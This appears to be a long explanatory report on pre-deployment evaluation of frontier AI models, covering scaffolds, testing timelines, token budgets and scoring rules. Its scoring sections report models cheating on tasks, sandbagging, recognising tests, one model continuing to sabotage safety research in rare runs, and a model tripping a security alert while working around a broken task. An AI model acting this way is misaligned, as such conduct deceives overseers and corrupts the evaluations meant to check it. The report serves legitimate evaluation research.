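| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
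| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The Gemini figures leave out sycophancy, so Gemini's row is not directly comparable with the others. Averaged over all the answers, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

Much of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce seems to come from a change in the questions rather than from the models becoming less safe. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and only the final call included the original wording. Gringras traced 150 questions and found answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at each stage where the model answered the parts. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the work, Gringras reported that restoring the options recovered 40 to 89% of the loss.

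The averages also combine effects that go in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator therefore can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's score.

Prompts can also interfere with a scaffold. When Gringras passed a benchmark's restrictive instructions to another agent framework running GPT-5.2, the instructions suppressed the framework's special functions in all ten cases. The run would still have produced a score, and someone who saw only that score would have attributed it to a scaffold that was barely working.

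Gringras wrote simple scaffolds for the study, so the results don't show how Claude Code or Codex would affect the same scores. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, although map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points without that model. The small average effects of ReAct and the critic suggest that many scaffolds make little difference to this kind of test if they leave the question intact. An evaluator has to read what reaches the model to find out whether the question is intact.

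### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same 200 tasks with the same budget, first in a neutral harness and then each in its own lab's harness.

| | Neutral harness | Own lab's harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
| Model B | 52% | 55% | 3 points |

The neutral scores support the claim that B does better than A in that harness, by four points. The other pair supports the claim that A does better than B, by seven points, when each model runs with its own lab's software. Each lab could truthfully advertise the result that favors its model.

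Each model's higher score is better evidence for a capability claim, because it shows what the model can do with good support. If A's lab had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached 60%, the neutral test alone would not have shown that A had reached it. But a company that plans to run A in its own software would probably learn more from the 48%. An evaluator should report all four numbers, since readers will want them for different purposes.

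The scores don't show why A gained so much. The neutral harness may lack a feature A needs, such as compaction, or A may have learned behaviors that work only in its own lab's software. The evaluator could find out more by running A in the harness from B's lab. A result near 60% would suggest that the neutral harness was lowering A's score, while a result near 48% would suggest that A depends on its own lab's harness.

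With only 200 tasks, chance could also explain some of these differences. B's lead in the neutral harness is 0.8 standard errors and A's lead in the other comparison is 1.4, both below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Only A's 14-point gain, at 2.8 standard errors, is large enough to rule out chance with some confidence. The evaluator could say that the choice of harness matters for A, but couldn't say which model is ahead in either comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gap, the evaluator would need to run each model on roughly 2,400 tasks, or fewer if it compared the results task by task.

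### A procedure for evaluators

1. **State the claim.** The evaluator should write down whether it is testing capability, comparing models or testing safeguards before it chooses a harness. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick the claim that best fits the scores.

2. **Run the lab's harness and another one.** The evaluator should put comparable effort into both. METR's early guidelines recommend improving a scaffold on a set of practice tasks, fixing the spurious failures, and then running the best version on the real test. The evaluator should choose that version by its practice scores, because picking the highest score on the real test would partly reward luck. A much lower score on the real test than in practice can mean that the scaffold fits the practice tasks too closely. METR described these guidelines as reasoned guesses, but separating practice from the final test is a standard precaution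 in machine learning.

3. **Fix the versions.** As with the model, the evaluator should record the version of each harness, along with every prompt, and keep copies where it can. If the lab updates its harness during the test, the evaluator should finish with the old version and then repeat some tasks with the new one. Switching halfway would mix two setups in one score.

4. **Keep the right to modify.** The contract should let the evaluator change the lab's harness without asking for approval, run other harnesses, and save full transcripts. When it does make changes, it should also run a sample of tasks in the original version, so that the lab can't blame a low score on the changes.

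5. **Publish the code or a full description.** Gringras recounts a joint exercise in late 2024 in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same set of school mathematics problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt, yet they got different results. They eventually traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the answers from the replies. A description therefore has to cover such details, as well as the tools, the retry rules and the way the harness shortens the history. If the lab's harness is secret, the evaluator can still publish its own code and list every change it made to the lab's. For safeguard tests, it may have to withhold the code from the public, because a harness that helps a tester get past the safeguards could also help an attacker.

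## Setting the calendar time and the compute budget

The lab decides when outsiders first get access to an unreleased model and when the model launches, so the evaluator has to fit its work in between. The evaluator faces four limits: the testing window, the budget for each attempt at a task, the rate limit and staff time. The rate limit is the number of tokens per minute that the lab's API will process for the evaluator, across all the attempts running at once. Staff time is the number of working days the evaluator's staff can spend on the work.

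A short window tightens the other three limits. The evaluator's total usage can't exceed the rate limit multiplied by the length of the window, and the evaluator has to divide that total among all its attempts. In the same few days, its staff have to set up the harness, find the faults, run the test, read the transcripts and write the report, mostly in that order.

### How long outside evaluators have had

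Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing durations that labs and evaluators have published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked it and advises readers to check the original sources. In the table below, the figures for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and for CAISI's work on Opus 4.5 are Chen's. Most of the others come from the system cards Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 (2025), Opus 4.6 (2026) and Opus 5 (2026), and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

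| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | "Three weeks" (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
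| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular, UK institute | Not stated |
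| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK institute | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Later in 2026 | UK institute | None |

The two figures for o3 may agree, since three weeks contain 15 business days. GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before release, is the only model whose access period comes close to the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice.

An evaluator can have less time to work than the length of its access suggests. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. The access window may also include weekends, waits for a corrected checkpoint and days when the API is down.

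The table can't show whether windows are shrinking across the industry, because many labs and evaluators never publish a duration and Chen left out models without one. The two July 2026 system cards describe the outside tests in some detail but don't give their length. A lab could easily add the start date, the end date and the number of working days.

The UK institute had no testing period for Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek, only selected American organisations could use that model, though Anthropic was working to expand access. The institute's findings on earlier models had led Anthropic to change its defences. A later review can still find problems, but too late for the lab to fix them before launch.

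### The testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early snapshot for three working days to see whether the model, working as a research assistant inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that its test could miss rare sabotage. It later told Anthropic that the findings appeared to hold for the final model.

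AISI had studied nearly the same question with Opus 4.5 in November, so it probably had most of the tasks and software ready. That would explain how it got usable results so quickly.

CAISI tested the model's biology and hacking abilities for one week each, possibly the same week. For hacking, it gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help security specialists with real tasks. The work found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic published no results from the biology test.

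Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another the following Monday. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

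Anthropic did not say how long Apollo had. Eight working days passed between the first checkpoint and the launch, and Chen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less time than that.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but called its process inadequate. He argued that three days are enough only for limited automated tests, and complained in the first part of the same review that labs now release models every month or two while outside testers get only days. The criticism seems right about Apollo's work, which needed new experiments. It is a little harsh on AISI's, because a prepared team can repeat an existing test in three days and learn something by comparing the results.

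Anthropic's own staff were short of time too, and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

Time also affected one of Anthropic's trials with people. Groups of biologists with doctoral-level training used a Claude model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and the groups had different numbers of days to work. Graders counted the critical failures in each set.

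| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Groups with more time did better on both measures. Opus 4.6 looks less helpful than Opus 4.5 here, but that could be entirely because its group had one day less. Anthropic itself pointed out this problem.

### When an evaluator should decline

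Apollo's decision makes sense if a clean result would hardly have changed a careful reader's mind. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one that recognises the test passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096,

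or 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how little a pass can mean. A line in a system card saying that Apollo had found no misalignment would probably have reassured many people far more than that.

Declining has drawbacks. The lab can launch anyway, as Anthropic did, and the public may not find out what the evaluator did learn. Apollo reduced the second problem by letting Anthropic publish Apollo's preliminary observations. An evaluator may also worry that the lab will invite someone less demanding next time.

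Publishing partial results from a capability test is usually better than publishing nothing, because a model that completes a dangerous task can do it, however rushed the test was. The case for declining to publish is strongest when the evaluator expects to report finding nothing, because a short test will often find nothing even when there is a danger.

Readers also need to know that the evaluator declined. Before starting, it should get the lab to agree either to publish the evaluator's reasons for declining or to leave the evaluator's name out of the system card. The evaluator could also publish a minimum time for each kind of assessment. Declining a three-day offer would then be routine, and nobody would need to read it as an accusation.

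### What a larger budget does to the score

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. This improvement required no particular technical skill from the operator, so a criminal with enough money could achieve it too.

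Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Suppose a model completes 10 steps on average with 10 million tokens and 15.9 steps with 100 million, a gain of 59%. If the pattern continued, doubling the budget to 200 million tokens would add 5.9 × log₁₀(2), or about 1.8 steps. Each further step takes more tokens than the last. The gains have to stop at step 32, but they were still continuing at the largest budget AISI tried.

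AISI found something similar on shorter hacking tasks, where models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. An evaluator with a budget of 5 million would have recorded that 8% as failures.

A model that fails a task under a limited budget might complete it with a larger one, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling. OpenAI describes its own GPT-5.6 results as a lower bound, partly because longer runs might reveal more.

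By this standard, CAISI's hacking test of Opus 4.6 probably left a lot unexplored. Its analyses used tens of millions of tokens. If that was the total, even 90 million tokens across 200 challenges would average 450,000 per challenge, and the whole test would have used fewer tokens than AISI allows for a single attempt on its simulated networks.

More compute doesn't improve results on every task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that models stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, so an evaluator with few tokens should save them for such tasks.

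Raising a model's effort setting can lower its score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at "high" effort and 59.5% at "max". The effort setting changes how the model reasons. A token cap only stops the model when it reaches the limit, so raising the cap alone should rarely lower the score, unless the model's behavior depends on how many tokens it has left.

Evaluators can still have good reason to use a low cap. When AISI estimates time horizons for hacking, it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the cap, models succeed on its tasks too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap also lets AISI compare models on the same terms.

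Even so, the same token cap can affect models unequally. AISI and Irregular both found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. A low cap therefore hides more of a newer model's ability and makes progress look slower than it is. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting scores at several budgets, along with the share of failed attempts that ran out of tokens. If most of them did, a larger budget would probably raise the score.

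OpenAI also asks evaluators to report the number of turns and attempts, the running time, the cost and, where possible, the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, a success costs $500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

Labs don't always report the compute budget behind an outside evaluator's result. On AISI's simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. Anthropic reported AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, along with AISI's warning that more tokens would probably improve performance. OpenAI gave no budget in its summary of the GPT-5.6 result, although six weeks earlier it had asked evaluators to report theirs.

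### How the rate limit sets the ceiling

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 tasks five times each, for 1,000 runs in all. The lab allows 2 million tokens a minute. The table shows how long the test takes if the evaluator uses the full rate day and night and every run uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per run | Total tokens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 billion | 21 hours |
| 10 million | 10 billion | 3.5 days |
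| 50 million | 50 billion | 17 days |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 35 days |

The most the evaluator can allow each run is

rate limit × running time / number of runs.

Three full days of running allow 8.6 million tokens per run. If the staff have only three days in total, and need the first for setup and the last for analysis, each run gets 2.9 million. The rate limit and the launch date rule out a budget of 100 million tokens without anyone at the lab having to forbid it. Readers of the published report might see only that the evaluator chose a budget of 2.9 million.

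The evaluator could keep the 100-million budget and do fewer runs. In three full days it could try 86 of the tasks once each. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be 5.4 percentage points, compared with at most 3.5 for the full test.

Having fewer runs is a more serious problem when the evaluator is looking for rare behaviour. In one of AISI's tests of Opus 5, the model took over a task in which it had supposedly already begun to compromise safety research. It actively continued to do so in 2 of 1,482 runs. At that rate, an evaluator with time for only 150 runs would have had an 82% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

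A higher rate limit would help more than anything else the lab could easily offer. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold during the summer 2026 investigation, and the same increase here would cut the 35 days to 3.5. The evaluator should estimate the limit it needs before signing and put it in the contract. Data from earlier tests can help. The Decoder reports that, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI, the number of tokens an agent needed rose as a power law with the time a human expert would take.

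Some delays would remain even with unlimited tokens. An agent has to finish one step before it starts the next, so a long run can take hours no matter how many others run in parallel. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, it raised the time limit per run from 5 hours to 12 so that slow reasoning wouldn't make runs time out. If each run takes 12 hours, an evaluator who waits for the full result before fixing the harness and trying again gets at most six rounds in three days.

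People also have to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take three people about seven working days. Another AI model can do some of the reading, as in METR's investigation, but then somebody has to check that model's work.

### The labs' case for speed

Every week that a finished model waits, the lab loses sales and a competitor may launch first. Labs also argue that delay can make people less safe. In its own tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Broad access would therefore give defenders a chance to repair their systems, and that chance might shrink as models get better at attacking. OpenAI also keeps testing its safeguards with automated attacks throughout deployment.

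The argument about defenders is a good reason to give them early access, but a weaker reason to give everyone access at once. OpenAI already has a programme that offers security professionals models with fewer safeguards, and could use it to let them start using a model while outside evaluators finish their work. Testing after launch is useful when a model runs on the lab's own machines, because the lab can still change the filters, but it is much less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

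Labs can also give evaluators more time with less delay to the launch, for example by letting them start on an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the test on the final model. Anthropic does something like this with its own slowest tests. It ran the expert and virology trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. The final check has to cover the ability being tested, because Anthropic has found that some snapshots do better at biology and others at hacking. Behaviour can change too. The released Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot AISI had tested, and mentioned being tested somewhat more often.

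Another way is to use a proxy, a model that stands in for the one under test. An evaluator can build and debug its harness on the lab's previous public model, which leaves the whole window for testing the new one. A proxy's result can sometimes replace a test altogether. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the company's highest level of hacking risk, and applied that conclusion to Terra and Luna, two smaller models that had done worse than Sol on simpler tests. This reasoning works only from a stronger model to a weaker one, so a reassuring result for last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

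Labs could also schedule the deepest assessments by the calendar instead of by launch. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports covering all its current models on a separate schedule from its releases. Outsiders can review such reports without a launch deadline. METR did this in March 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), a month after that model's launch. But one claim it reviewed, that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, relied partly on the outside tests from before the launch. A later review has the same gaps as those tests unless the reviewers can run new tests.

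A fixed calendar could also let several models launch between assessments, if labs release one every month or two. Anthropic partly deals with this by explaining in each system card how the new model changes its latest Risk Report. A stronger rule would require a full outside test before launch whenever a model is clearly more capable than the last one that outsiders assessed in depth. The lab shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a model meets that condition, because it wants to launch quickly.

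## Scoring the runs and deciding what counts as a success

The scoring code marks each run as a pass or a fail, and some of those marks will be misleading. A model may have passed by cheating, refused a task it could have done, failed because the task was impossible, or behaved well because it recognised a test. Someone has to decide how to treat these cases before the pass rate can count as a finding.

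### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received a setup guide for Codex and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR ran its standard software tasks in its own ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that scaffold. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

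| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The interval for the standard rule is much narrower, but it ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. It covers only the uncertainty that remains after the evaluator has chosen a rule, and the choice of rule had a larger effect on the estimate.

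METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied more on the lab's own results when the outside test became too hard to score. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

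In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the first count of successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI. People then reviewed the runs, found that some successes came from cheating, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose a model attempts 100 runs. It passes 40 cleanly, fails 30 and cheats in the other 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheats | Calculation | Score | Honest success rate this assumes in those 30 runs |
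|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 / 100 | 40% | 0% |
| Dropped | 40 / 70 | 57% | 57% |
| Passes | 70 / 100 | 70% | 100% |

The evaluator would like to know how often the model would have succeeded in those 30 runs without the shortcut. If that rate is c, the score without cheating is 40 + 30c percent. Dropping the 30 runs gives 57%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it, 57% is too high.

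More runs would reduce the standard error of the 40% score, which is about five points, but the 30-point gap between the rules would remain. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the 30 runs. If the model then solved six of them legitimately, the score would be 46%. A short testing window may not leave time for this.

Time horizons can exaggerate the effect. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the next invented example, the model makes 100 attempts at each length and cheats more on longer tasks.

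| Human time for the task | Clean passes | Cheats | Score if cheats fail | Score if dropped | Score if cheats pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 70 | 5 | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 45 | 20 | 45% | 56% | 65% |
| 64 hours | 20 | 35 | 20% | 31% | 55% |

Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives a time horizon of about 12 hours if cheating runs count as failures and 22 hours if the evaluator drops them. If they count as passes, the model still scores above 50% on the longest tasks, so any estimate requires extending the curve past the data. Sol's 270-hour estimate probably also came from extending the curve, since METR says that figure is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

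For most claims about useful work, a cheat should count as a failure, because the person who wanted the work done didn't get it. But this rule underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut instead. In a test of dangerous abilities, an underestimate is the less safe mistake, because it may mean the lab doesn't have to add safeguards. The 40% is then better read as a lower bound. Cheating can also take a lot of skill, and an evaluator interested in hacking may learn more from a cheat than from the intended solution. The evaluator should report such cases separately, because they still aren't evidence that the model has the skill the task was meant to test.

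The evaluator can also cause some of the cheating. METR believes the cheating rate depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task. If the instructions don't say whether the model may search the internet, it is hard to call a search cheating. The scoring rule also has to cover a model that tries a forbidden shortcut, fails, and then solves the task properly. METR's standard rule refers to attempts, but another evaluator could reasonably disqualify only runs where the shortcut produced the answer.

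### Refusals and broken tasks

OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected a result and how many runs they spoiled. A refusal is what the lab wants in a test of safeguards, but it reveals little about ability in a capability test, so counting it as a failure there makes the model look less capable than it is. Dropping refusals can also mislead, because a model tends to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous. It is better to repeat the tasks on a version of the model without safeguards, like the one METR had for Sol, but only the lab can supply it.

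Refusals can also hide bad behaviour. In the UK institute's sabotage tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 60% of the time and Opus 4.6 refused 26%. If each model were to sabotage 1% of the work it agreed to do, 500 interactions would produce, on average, two cases of sabotage from Opus 4.5 and between three and four from Opus 4.6. The older model would look safer only because it did less work. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing the cases of sabotage by the number of interactions in which the model took part.

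Broken tasks include those with missing files, unreliable tools, wrong answer keys or requirements that the instructions never mention. They are common even in carefully made tests, as Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath showed. Looking for broken tasks only among the failures can only raise the score, while checking just the passes for cheating can only lower it, so both checks need a sample of passes and failures. An evaluator that removes a broken task should remove it for every model in the comparison, including any that passed it.

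An impossible task may also lead a model to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Counting that run as an ordinary failure would understate the model's skill and leave out its most important behaviour, the attempts to get around the problem.

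### Why scoring needs transcripts and raw reasoning

Scoring code usually checks only the final answer, so someone has to read the run to find out how the model got there. AISI used another AI model to review complete runs from its hacking tests. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that the rate depends substantially on how a lab trains its model and not just on ability.

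AISI checked its automated reviewer against examples of cheating that people had identified, and treats the resulting counts as a lower bound. Even a fairly good reviewer can shift a score. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 runs, the reviewer catches 80% of the 30 cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the 40 honest passes. It misses six cheats and disqualifies two honest passes, so the model scores 44% instead of 40%. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for its published capability results. They know of no successful cheat in those results, but acknowledge that reading by hand slows down reliable evaluations.

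Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models AISI tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, and they may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the raw reasoning helps more, but models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7 decides at each step how much to reason, and it rarely produced any reasoning for the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

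An evaluator that runs its own harness can record every action the model takes through it, but the lab can still withhold the raw reasoning. If the lab runs the harness, it can withhold the actions too. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of its analysis of reasoning. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. How well an outsider can check a score therefore depends on the model and on whether the lab trusts that outsider.

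A model's raw reasoning is especially useful for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a wrong answer given on purpose can look exactly like an honest mistake. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how reading GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely and also exposed many cases of cheating.

This works only if the reasoning reasonably reflects what the model is doing. A lab that punishes suspicious reasoning during training may teach the model to leave it out. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this with Sol. It also argued that a future model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might only have learned to escape detection. METR wrote that ruling this out would require deep access to the lab's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

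Before testing starts, an evaluator should make sure the contract gives it access to the model's raw reasoning. If the lab refuses, the evaluator should report the refusal next to the score and list the checks it couldn't make.

### When the model suspects a test

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by suggesting in the context that a high score might lead the developers to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with in none of the counterfactual versions.

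The correct answers are evidence of ability, whatever the model suspected. They are weaker evidence that it would never sandbag, since it may have answered honestly because it saw through the scenario. The difference between 52% and zero suggests that the scenario itself made the model suspicious. Without the model's reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the near-perfect scores.

Evaluation awareness seems to be rising. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn gave figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

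They also don't all measure the same thing. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. A model might also suspect a test during real work, in which case the 96% would be less informative about its behaviour after release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models can tell evaluation from deployment and how readily they do so.

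Low disclosure makes it harder to rule out sandbagging by reading transcripts. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, it had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals and sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains the reasoning behind such a check: a model might sometimes sandbag silently, but it would probably mention it at least once. This reasoning has some merit, because if a model admitted to sandbagging in 2.3% of the runs where it did so, 100 such runs would contain at least one admission about 90% of the time. But the calculation assumes that each run is an independent chance to catch the model. Mowshowitz expects the argument to fail when models become dangerous, and it would fail completely for a model that had learned never to mention sandbagging.

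It is better to keep every run, including those in which the model suspected a test, and report the behaviour separately for runs with and without signs of awareness. Suppose 1,000 runs contain no misbehaviour. With 95% confidence, the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If the evaluator discards 96% of the runs because the model suspected a test, the remaining 40 can only show that the rate is below about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual in some way that kept the model from becoming suspicious. It also helps to change the scenario or the model's internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes, though changing internal activity requires white-box access.

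### Who should set the rules, and when

The evaluator should write its scoring rules before it sees any results. Otherwise it could pick whichever score (40%, 57% or 70%) best fit the conclusion it expected, perhaps without noticing. The lab also has a stake in the score, so it shouldn't choose the rules.

METR already had a standard rule for treating cheating when it evaluated Sol, so readers can tell that it did not choose 11.3 hours after comparing the three results. But METR did not trust the number this rule produced. If it had published only that number and its interval, Sol's result would have looked like any other. An evaluator should therefore choose in advance which treatment of cheating will produce its main result, and publish the results from the other treatments beside it.

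No set of rules will cover every case. When a new one comes up, the evaluator can record the decision and the reason for it, then apply the same decision to every model. A second person could grade a sample of the disputed runs without knowing which model produced them or how the grade would affect the score. Frequent disagreement between the two graders would suggest that the rule was too vague.

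The lab may still know useful facts, for example that its API was failing on a certain day or that a task resembles material in the training data. It should submit these as evidence and leave the decision to the evaluator. If the two still disagree, the report can print the lab's comment beside the evaluator's score.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 shows why the lab's interpretation also needs to be separate. With ten business days of API access and five tasks, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR wrote that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

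In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That can be true without conflicting with anything METR wrote. But findings can be consistent with a conclusion and still give it little support, and a hurried reader could easily take the sentence to mean that an outsider had checked Anthropic's decision.

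METR's recent evaluations also rely less on counting passes. One of the five tasks for Opus 5.5 was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where success is a matter of degree. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments that people had rated. In June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It gave no time horizon and instead judged that Mythos 5 likely could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

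Harder tasks can make scores informative again for a while. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But much of research has no answer that a program can check, so the evaluator has to rely on judgement or other evidence there.

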